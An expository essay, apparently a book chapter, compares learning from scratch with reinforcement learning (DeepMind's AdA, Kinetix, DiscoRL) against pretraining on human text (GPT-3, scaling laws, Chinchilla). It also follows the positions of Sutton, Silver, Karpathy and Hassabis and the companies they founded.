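MuZero gets its target probabilities from a tree search. Muesli gets them with less computation, by multiplying each action's current probability by the exponential of its advantage, which is how much better than average the action seems to be. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and advantages of −1, 0 and 1 after scaling. The products are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.54. Dividing each by their sum gives targets of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the network learns to favour the third action.

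Prioritised level replay chooses the training tasks. It keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions have recently been poor. A fifth of the time, AdA trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise, the system draws a new task from the pool, lets AdA play it without learning, and calculates the average size of

$$\left|\,r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\right|$$

which is the gap between the return that AdA expected, $\hat v_t$, and the one it expects a step later, including the reward $r_t$ in between. If this surprise is larger than that of the lowest-ranked task in the archive, the new task replaces it. The calculation uses only the last trial. Surprise in earlier trials may just reflect exploration, while surprise in the last one suggests that AdA still hasn't worked out the task. Training with this method gave much better results than training on randomly chosen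 tasks.

The last component is distillation. The team first trained a smaller agent from scratch for 25 billion steps. AdA then spent its first 4 billion steps learning to match this teacher's action probabilities, alongside ordinary RL. Without a teacher, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher the larger model did better. Distillation helped even when the student was the same size as its teacher and the total amount of experience was the same. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks pick up bad internal representations early in RL, which a fresh student can avoid. This stage used no human examples either, because the teacher had learned from reward alone.

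### How much experience AdA needed

The main single-player version had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps. At 7.5 steps a second,

$$\frac{100\times10^{9}}{7.5}\approx1.3\times10^{10}\text{ seconds}\approx420\text{ years.}$$

The teacher's training adds about another 105 years. The two stages took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, and AdA was still improving at the end. OpenAI Five had about a hundred times as much experience, all in one game.

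AdA cannot have memorised the task pool. A trial lasts at least 75 steps, so 100 billion steps allow at most 1.3 billion trials, enough to try about 5% of the tasks once each.

### AdA compared with people

On more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, AdA scored higher on its last trial when it was given more trials. It had trained with up to six trials but kept improving up to 13. A version trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory could keep improving for more than half an hour. A separate version for one or two players improved on almost 90% of cooperative tasks, and within an episode, pairs of agents learned to divide the work.

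To compare AdA with people, the team wrote 30 single-player tasks and recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. AdA's median score rose with extra trials about as steeply as the players' did. Absolute scores were harder to compare because some players reported lag in the game.

The claim of a "human timescale" therefore holds only for learning within a session. Before that, AdA had spent centuries in XLand, while the players had done 23 tasks there. But the players also had a lifetime's knowledge of objects and tools, which AdA had to learn from scratch.

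People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Spacer Tool, in which the player has to bring two objects together although touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which XLand tasks very rarely require. But AdA solved a version of Small Workstation that the human players did not. In this task the player combines eight objects on a plateau, where a clumsy movement can knock them over the edge.

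Demonstrations did not help AdA with Spacer Tool. An expert human controlled AdA's character for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. One demonstration corrected AdA in a simple task where it tended to go to the wrong cube. Bauer and colleagues suggest that tasks like Spacer Tool were too different from anything in training for a demonstration to help. AdA's fast learning seems specific to the kinds of task that are common in XLand.

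AdA also did not adjust its exploration to the number of trials it had, although it receives the number remaining as an input. A good player with eight trials might sacrifice reward in the first to gather information, but AdA's first-trial scores were the same whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues note that this may be the best policy for XLand's tasks or may reflect a flaw in the training.

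### Scaling

By 2023, researchers had shown that language models improve predictably with size and data. Bauer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agents trained from scratch with RL.

| What increased | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 to 265 million parameters | Better scores for the same number of steps |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Better scores, even for the same computation |
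| Task pool | 200 million to 25 billion tasks | Better scores, with more benefit for the larger of two models |
| Variety of worlds | One empty room or many layouts | In the empty room, models above 42 million parameters did worse; with many layouts, gains continued to at least 75 million |

The gains from model size and memory followed roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, as they do for language models. The gains were largest on the hardest tasks and with the most trials. However, the largest Transformer was only 44 times the size of the smallest, which is a narrow range for establishing a scaling law.

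The results also depend on how computation is counted. For the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters, because the largest model could train for only 5 billion steps while the smallest could train for 97 billion. The team suspected that its software ran large models inefficiently when they chose actions one at a time. When it counted only the computation used for learning, larger models still did better.

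The empty-room result may matter most for the wider plan, because it suggests that a larger agent needs a richer world as well as more tasks. People have to design that world, or at least the program that generates it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the agents in the two settings had different teachers. But if larger agents do need richer worlds, learning from scratch removes the need for human data but requires ever better environments.

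### Beyond XLand

DeepMind did not test its agent outside XLand in either paper. Every held-out task used the same controls and physics, and a small set of familiar shapes and colours. The results are strong evidence that an agent can generalise across a large family of tasks that people have defined, but they do not show that anything AdA learned would help it in another video game or in a real kitchen. Bauer and colleagues hoped that such models might become a default starting point for real-world control problems, but they did not test this.

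Other researchers could not run the test because DeepMind did not release XLand. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built an open substitute, *XLand-MiniGrid*, on a flat grid with similar goals and production rules. It runs at millions of steps a second. They point out that the five weeks of training AdA needed is beyond most academic laboratories. Their agent was still well short of the best possible performance on the hardest set of tasks after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA took. It also did much worse on types of goal it had not met in training.

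Nikulin and colleagues used a simple recurrent network, the kind of memory that had failed in AdA's own tests, and they hid the goal from the agent as well as the rules. Their result therefore doesn't refute the AdA approach, but it does show that a huge amount of experience is not enough without the other components.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Each contains shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Puzzles of this form include walking robots, a pinball table and a car that has to jump a gap. After training for 5 billion steps on random puzzles, agents could solve most of the small hand-made puzzles and some of the medium-sized ones, none of which they had seen before. They improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones,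 perhaps because more of the large random puzzles were impossible.

Prioritised level replay, which had helped AdA a great deal, was no better than random selection in Kinetix. This may be because most random Kinetix puzzles are trivial or unsolvable, whereas AdA's generator built each task around a chain of rules leading to the goal. Matthews and colleagues instead ranked puzzles by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A puzzle the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and an impossible one scores 0.

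They compare this broad training to the pretraining of a language model, and their clearest result supports the comparison. In the puzzle with the car, the agent has to back away from its target to gain speed for the jump. An agent trained only on this puzzle, from random weights, never succeeded in a billion steps. The general agent had never seen the puzzle but solved it about 5% of the time, which gave RL enough successes to learn from, and a little further training made it reliable. Its advantage came entirely from training on generated puzzles, with no human data. However, general training made the difference between complete failure and reliable success on only 2 of the 74 hand-made puzzles.

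## The case that language pretraining had to come first

Three years before DeepMind introduced AdA, OpenAI found that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could similarly adapt to a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI had not built a task generator, a curriculum or a reward to teach it this. Some researchers who had worked on games came to believe that they had approached the problem in the wrong order, and that RL could do little for a general agent until pretraining had given it knowledge to build on.

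### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, each trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of that text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages linked on Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI favoured the sources it considered better, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the crawl.

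One test used words with random punctuation between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The prompt contained up to 100 of these strings, each followed by the clean word, and then a new string. GPT-3 predicted what came next. Ordinary text contains many passages that repeat a pattern, such as lists or exercises with answers, and a network predicts the later lines better if it can work out the pattern from the earlier ones. AdA's training favoured using early trials for much the same reason.

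| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing punctuation from inside a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On TriviaQA, a rival system trained on such questions and able to search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. The punctuation task is the best evidence of learning from the prompt, because it is unlikely to appear in the training text and GPT-3 mostly failed it without examples. For more familiar tasks, OpenAI could not tell whether the model was learning something new or recognising something from its training.

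Most scores rose smoothly with model size, but arithmetic improved suddenly. A model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right only about half the time, while GPT-3 got all of them right, along with 80% of three-digit additions. GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

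GPT-3 also wrote short news articles that people could tell from real ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But it contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. OpenAI's researchers expected prediction alone to reach a limit, partly because a useful assistant has to pursue goals. They suggested adding images, learning the objective from people, and fine-tuning with RL, so the case for language models allowed for RL as a later stage from the start.

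### Predictable gains from scale

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model of this size would be worth its cost. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, which is the average penalty $-\log p$ per token. They found that it followed simple power laws:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

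Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $N_c$ and $C_c$ are constants. Each law holds when no other factor limits the model's performance. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Using ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. The network's exact shape had little effect on the loss.

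These gains were small for the money, but a laboratory could estimate them before spending it. GPT-3 and its smaller versions extended the trend over another hundredfold increase in computation, departing only slightly from the predicted curve. Researchers had no comparable forecast for learning from scratch in 2020, and DeepMind's scaling results for AdA came three years later.

The forecasts had limits too, since researchers could not predict from the loss when a model would learn to add. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits to data whose slopes can change from one range to another.

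Kaplan and colleagues were also wrong about how to use extra computation. They had advised spending most of it on larger models, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) tested this with more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally. With 100 times the computation, the older rule makes the model 29 times larger and the training data about 3.5 times larger, while the newer rule makes both ten times larger.

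The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, clearly outperformed both GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Gopher is the fairer comparison because it used the same amount of computation as Chinchilla, while GPT-3 used only about half as much. Following this rule made the approach more dependent on human writing, since each larger model would need proportionally more text.

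### Why Universe came too early

Four years before GPT-3, OpenAI tried a different route to general ability. In December 2016 it released Universe, which let an agent see a computer screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse. Jack Clark (2016) of OpenAI wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that the effort spent on Universe suggested the new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that the most important thing to come out of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms, which researchers could then apply to robotics or language. OpenAI instead got its general-purpose model from language, and developers later built computer-using agents on top of such models.

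*Universe* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of its platform of the same name, already identified the main weakness of learning from scratch. Each new agent would "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" and carry nothing over to its next task. OpenAI proposed training a single agent on many tasks so that it would build up knowledge of the world and reusable strategies. DeepMind later tried the same approach in XLand, while GPT-3 acquired reusable knowledge from text.

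Universe showed that turning existing software into training tasks takes a lot of work. It launched with 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 had a reward function, and OpenAI had to build a separate neural network to read the scores off the screen. RL worked well when reward came quickly. After an hour of training, an agent won at a sped-up version of *Pong* by 17 points, while human players lost by 11. Some browser tasks were too hard for RL agents to solve through exploration, but OpenAI could solve them by training agents to copy human demonstrations.

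Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, gave his explanation to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, because he wanted something more like an accountant, which could do knowledge work in the real digital world. But he now thinks his own project was far too early. Its agents received rewards too rarely, and they lacked what he calls the "power of representation" that a network gets from pretraining.

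One of the Universe tasks illustrates his point. The agent received the details of a flight and had to search for that flight on an airline-booking site. To a network with random weights, the word "departure" is a pattern of pixels like any other. The agent would have to fill in the right fields with a valid city and date, and press the right button, all by chance, before it received any reward. A pretrained model already associates "departure" with a city and a date, and has learned roughly what a search button does, so some of its early attempts will succeed.

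This argument is strongest for tasks that depend on human conventions. An agent can discover by experiment that a slab makes a good ramp, but it would need to make very many bookings to learn what "non-refundable" means from reward alone. AlphaZero's success is consistent with this argument, because the rules of chess contain everything a player needs to know.

Kinetix is a better objection, because its general agent got its head start on the car puzzle from generated puzzles, without any text. So the evidence for broad pretraining is stronger than the evidence that the pretraining has to be on language. But nobody has written a program that teaches an agent what "non-refundable" means without drawing on human writing or human customers.

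### What Hassabis says he misjudged

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had a more basic doubt about language models. DeepMind's original business plan called it a mistake to see language as the expression of intelligence. Hassabis believed that an intelligent machine would have to act, in a robot's body or a simulated world. After ChatGPT's release, he told his biographer that he had misjudged how much language reveals about the world and how much of it a model would need.

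Hassabis's doubt about what language reveals came from the grounding problem, the question of how a system connects words to the things they stand for. An AI system of the 1990s might store the statement that a dog has legs but be unable to find the legs in a picture. Hassabis used to think that a person who read all of Wikipedia would know quite a lot, but not how heavy a glass feels or what happens when it falls. He now thinks language is more grounded than he had assumed, and points out that the people who give language models feedback have experienced the world themselves.

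GPT-3's abilities probably came from the text it was trained on, since it showed a wide range of them before it had received any feedback. People who have seen dropped glasses break write about it, and a model that predicts their sentences has to learn some of the regularities behind them. GPT-3's trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge shows that this left gaps, at least at that scale.

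Hassabis also expected human experience to be far too varied for any collection of text to cover. A few years earlier he might have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour would take about $10^{50}$ bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around $10^{13}$, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to capture most of what people do.

This estimate is loose, because it counts words rather than experiences, and the main evidence that the internet covers enough is that models trained on it work well. But Hassabis reasonably concludes from it that training on this much text could have failed. If 14 trillion words had produced a poor model, he would have concluded that AI was still many orders of magnitude away from understanding civilisation. On his account, the success of language models showed how much human text contains, which nobody could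 have been sure of in 2016.

### How the laboratories changed course

Many of the people who built the game environments also built the language models. OpenAI's credits for Universe include Clark, Sutskever, Tom Brown, Alec Radford and Dario Amodei, and all five co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

OpenAI's robotics team was a casualty of the change. In 2019 it had demonstrated a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, using a model with 13,000 years of accumulated experience. The best version succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. OpenAI decided in October 2020, a few months after GPT-3, to stop this research. The decision became public in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it in a podcast, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*

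Zaremba said the team had expected to go very far with RL and data its systems generated themselves. He had since come to believe that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no equivalent of the internet's text to pretrain on. He thought a powerful video model might fill the gap, but video needs far more computation because a written word conveys so much in a few bits.

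The factor of 100 was an informal remark, not a measurement. Zaremba also said that he still believed in the team's approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a slightly different reason in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, saying that RL with human feedback was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suggested that commercial pressure may also have played a part, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and licensed GPT-3. These reasons support the claim that progress took fewer resources with pretraining, but they don't show that learning from scratch would have failed with more time and money.

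DeepMind changed more gradually. The Chinchilla team included Oriol Vinyals, who had led AlphaStar, and Laurent Sifre, who had worked on MuZero. Two months after Chinchilla, *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, DeepMind's attempt to build a general agent the way OpenAI had built a general language model. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into tokens, and trained a single Transformer to predict the right tokens. Gato trained on 604 tasks and could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with the same weights.

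Gato learned by imitation rather than from reward. Much of its game data recorded the play of specialist RL agents, so it still depended on RL for those examples. According to the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it played worse than such specialists. Although Gato was trained like GPT-3, it lacked GPT-3's most useful ability, which was learning new tasks from examples in the prompt. Its input was too short to hold enough examples, so it needed fine-tuning for new tasks.

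DeepMind took the approach further with a robotics model, *RoboCat* (2023), which trained in much the same way as Gato and covered 253 tasks on simulated and real robots. After fine-tuning on a new task, RoboCat practised it to generate more data, which DeepMind added to the next round of training. This restored some of the role of trial and error, but only after a stage of imitation.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. ChatGPT had taken Google by surprise, and Google's own chatbot, Bard, had started badly. The merged laboratory developed Gemini, the family of language models that replaced Bard. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, argues that Hassabis had no scientific interest in language models and spread the laboratory's efforts too widely.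 DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, though, suggests that the laboratory took language seriously before ChatGPT. It was also still pursuing learning from scratch, and published its results on AdA in the same year as the merger.

Several leading figures from the game-playing projects have since left. Antonoglou founded ReflectionAI, and Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to return to learning from experience. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Vinyals was leaving Google to help found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

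Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026. He is now the lab's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab's daily operations and the development of Gemini. In a message quoted in eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), Hassabis wrote that general AI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture.

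### Sutton's objection

Sutton replies that imitating text gives a system neither a goal nor a ground truth. Imitation provides no basis for ranking outcomes, and a model can correctly predict what somebody wrote even when the writer was wrong. If 19 out of 20 people on a forum give the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem, pretraining on the forum teaches a model to give that answer 95% of the time, and penalises it for answering correctly more often than the people it imitates.

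This criticism is correct about pretraining alone, and OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged much of it in 2020. But the case for pretraining first doesn't require text to supply a goal, because RL can supply one later. In the forum example, the model still gives the right answer about once in 20 attempts. If an automatic check can recognise that answer, RL can reinforce it and make it the usual response. Pretraining only has to make correct answers likely enough to appear during RL, even if wrong answers are more likely at first.

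This reply is weaker where human approval has to replace the automatic check, because people may approve of the forum's wrong answer. Sutton's complaint about ground truth therefore still applies to much of what language models do, such as giving advice.

The disagreement also concerns how animals learn. Patel put Sutton's view to Karpathy, saying that an animal is born without labelled data or language and has to make sense of everything at once, and asked why an AI system shouldn't do the same. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born, before it has had time to learn how by trial and error. That ability comes from evolution. Since nobody knows how to rerun evolution, Karpathy regards pretraining as a "crappy" but practical substitute.

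Patel pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes of information, too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, whereas pretraining fills a network with knowledge. Karpathy largely accepted this, but said that pretraining also builds the machinery that lets a model learn from its prompt, which is separate from storing facts. GPT-3's results on the punctuation task support him, since stored facts would not have helped much there.

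Karpathy suspects that the stored knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too heavily and perform badly on anything unlike the internet. He wants researchers to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that reasons and solves problems. If that is the valuable part, text may not be the only way to produce it. AdA also learned how to learn, from generated tasks and reward alone, although DeepMind never showed that this ability worked outside XLand.

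## The case that human data is a shortcut with a ceiling

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, don't deny that language models overtook agents trained from scratch. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that language models were "an amazing scientific breakthrough", though he put the skilled use of language at only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Both think human text took the field a long way quickly but will eventually hold it back. Each has started a company on that premise, but they chose very different ways to train an agent.

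### Why both sides claim the bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that researchers who build in their own knowledge of a problem make quick gains but then fall behind search and learning. In chess, for example, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that searched much deeper.

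Supporters of language models see GPT-3 as another example of Sutton's "bitter lesson", because nobody programmed it with rules of grammar and its predictions improved steadily with computation. Supporters of learning from scratch reply that a model trained on text contains much that people worked out. Sutton ended his essay by advising researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and AlphaZero follows that advice more closely than GPT-3 does.

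Both readings are possible because text differs from the knowledge the essay mainly criticised, which experts code by hand and can improve only with more labour. Text was already on the internet and programs could collect it, so it let laboratories use far more computation. Sutton now accepts both readings. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were at first a positive example of the lesson, but may become a negative one because the internet is finite. How much this limit matters depends on how soon the text runs out and whether RL can improve a pretrained model beyond what it learns from text.

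### How close the limit is

In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued that laboratories had used, or soon would use, most of the data that could improve a strong model. They described progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing" but gave no measurements.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. They expected laboratories to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 46,000 times as much computation to train as Chinchilla. The date is uncertain because laboratories can delay it by reusing text or finding private sources,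 or bring it forward by training smaller models on more text.

Silver and Sutton also argued that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs can't be in existing data. That is true of the finished discovery, but a new proof may combine steps that people have written down many times. Systems built on pretrained models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

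These systems also used RL, often with automatic checks, and Silver and Sutton would count that as experience. The results therefore support their claim that experience can take a system past what people know. But the results also weaken the case for leaving out human text, because starting from it did not prevent these discoveries.

### What learning from experience would change

The essay proposes four changes to how AI agents learn. The first is to give an agent one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. A chatbot usually handles a short conversation and carries little over to the next. A health assistant with a long stream could track a person's sleep and exercise, check whether last month's advice worked, and accept worse short-term results for a later benefit.

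Sparse rewards are harder to learn from in long streams. If an assistant finds out after six months that its user is fitter, thousands of its suggestions may have contributed, and it is hard to tell which ones did. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents will need better ways to estimate value from an unfinished stream.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to act through more than conversation. Animals have no separate channel for language, and even speech uses the same muscles and senses as their other actions. An AI agent could operate a computer, run code, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. They cited early agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were built on language models and could use a computer through its ordinary screen and controls.

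The most important change for the argument is to the reward. In what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, an expert reads a cake recipe and decides whether it is good. With a grounded reward, someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted. Both involve a person, but only the grounded reward measures the result of using the recipe. An agent trained on prejudgement can't learn a better recipe if the expert wrongly rejects it after reading it.

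A general assistant also needs different rewards for different users. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward by combining measurements. For the request "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked:

$$r = w_1\,(\text{fall in resting heart rate}) + w_2\,(\text{sleep}) + w_3\,(\text{steps})$$

The agent learns to increase $r$, while occasional feedback from the user adjusts the weights $w$. If the assistant pushes its user to walk at midnight, the user complains and $w_3$ falls. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

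This partly answers the objection that useful work has no score like the result of a Go game. But the reward network has to connect fitness with heart rate and sleep. That connection is easiest to learn from human text, so an agent could learn its skills from experience and still depend on pretraining to interpret its goals.

### Thinking beyond human ideas

The last change is to let agents reason in ways that people don't. Language models reason largely in words, and Silver and Sutton think more efficient forms of computation surely exist. They also worry that agents trained on human thought will inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each view required people to test their ideas against the world.

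In a 2026 interview with *Wired*, Silver used a similar thought experiment about a society that believes the Earth is flat. A model trained to imitate everything that society wrote would learn that the Earth is flat, and training it on more of the society's writing would not correct the error.

The argument works against pure imitation, but it is weaker against a model that learns to reason about what it has read. The same society might have recorded that ships disappear hull first over the horizon and that the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon. Those records are evidence against its belief that the Earth is flat, and a reasoning model could use them, as people did. It still couldn't answer questions that depend on observations nobody had made, unless it could make them itself.

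Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that a person who changes how a field thinks has usually absorbed its existing knowledge first, and then forms new abstractions from experience. He said that today's systems lack the ability to form such abstractions. His description is a better argument for adding experience to human knowledge than for starting without that knowledge.

The leading example in Silver and Sutton's essay, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, also started from human knowledge. Its network was pretrained on code and mathematical text, then learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people before generating 100 million more through RL. The essay also cites DeepSeek's R1, another pretrained language model that improved through RL. Both examples show how far experience can extend a pretrained model, but they don't test whether the model needed the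 pretraining.

In their essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that older RL agents had never got from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended real problems, and that human data had offered a solution. But they thought the field had lost the ability of a system like AlphaZero to discover its own knowledge. They wanted to combine that ability with the breadth of language models, and did not call for a return to learning from scratch. Most laboratories that train language models with RL could agree with much of this, though Silver's company has since taken a stricter position.

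### DiscoRL: learning how to learn from reward

This camp's strongest recent result is DiscoRL, a learning algorithm that a machine discovered. A DeepMind team that included Silver described it in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2025).

In MuZero, people wrote the formulas for the training targets. DiscoRL replaces these formulas with a second network, the meta-network. The meta-network takes in a stretch of an agent's play, with the rewards and the agent's predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

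Many agents learn this way at once, in different games. An outer training stage adjusts the meta-network so that agents following its targets earn more reward. Some of the agents' predictions have no assigned meaning, so the meta-network can find its own quantities for them to predict. The process uses no records of human play.

Oh and colleagues first ran the discovery process on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, scored higher on those games than any earlier RL method, including MuZero. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, none of which were used in discovery. They then ran the process on 103 environments made up of the Atari games, ProcGen and 30 tasks in a 3D world. The resulting rule, Disco103, did better on further unseen tests and reached human level in Crafter, a small survival game. A rule discovered in simple grid worlds transferred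 much less well to Atari. Like the empty-room test with AdA, this suggests that learning from scratch benefits from richer environments.

DiscoRL fits Sutton's advice about meta-methods well, since it used computation to find a learning rule, which researchers had done by hand for decades. However, only the rule carried over to a new game, where the agent started again from random weights. A better rule makes learning faster, but it doesn't give an agent the head start that pretraining does.

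### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported his view that only RL can take AI beyond human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. It would learn in a simulated world built for the purpose, without pretraining or imitation.

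This is close to the plan behind XLand, with far more money. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026), and by September had hired several of Silver's former colleagues. Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand, leads its science team, and Junhyuk Oh, who led DiscoRL, runs its work on RL. In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a deal for computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

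By early December 2026, Ineffable had published no technical result. Its funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, and DiscoRL gives it a promising tool, but neither shows whether skills learned in a generated world are useful outside it, a question XLand left open. Czarnecki and Oh also worked on AlphaStar, which played much worse without human replays, so they know how hard it can be to master a complicated game without imitating humans.

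### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. They think an agent should learn from the real world throughout its life, and they object to human-built simulators for much the same reason they object to human datasets.

Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations. An approximation that is good for one part of the world will be poor for another, so the agent must keep learning as its circumstances change. Training beforehand would not remove that need, because the agent could not store everything it might have to know.

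The hypothesis is an argument against simulators as well as frozen language models. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that using synthetic data, which a program generates for training, was "just a big mistake", because a small program can only produce a small world. That world would leave out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors, or what another person is thinking. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should sense its surroundings before anyone could generate the right synthetic data. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need that work done first.

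The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and then adapted their systems to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they differed from reality. His reply shows only that simulation needs continuing human work, which may be worth paying for in a valuable task like driving. That work is a more serious problem for a general agent, which would need a simulator for almost everything.

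Javed accepts learning from a simulator that the agent builds for itself, meaning a dynamics model that it corrects from experience. Sutton said that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it, although MuZero had done so. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models with abstractions that the agent discovers. MuZero's model predicts one move at a time, while a person planning a trip thinks about taking a flight without considering each step through the airport.

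Sutton's proposed design for such an agent is called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises it as an RL agent that plans with a learned model and keeps creating its own abstractions. For example, a household robot might notice that being at its charger is useful and set itself the task of getting there. It would learn a policy for that task, then learn how long the trip takes and how much power it uses. It could then treat "go to the charger" as a single action in a larger plan.

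Oak Lab is less strict than Ineffable about human data. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. Sutton expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, instead of training every robot from scratch. Oak Lab disagrees with today's laboratories mainly about what happens after release, when a language model's weights normally stay fixed.

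### Why networks stop learning

Leaving training switched on does not work well, for two reasons. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knows. Javed said that the coding tool Cursor avoids this by collecting examples from many users and updating its model on all the examples together. A personal assistant or a robot has only one stream of experience, in which successive examples may all be about the same thing.

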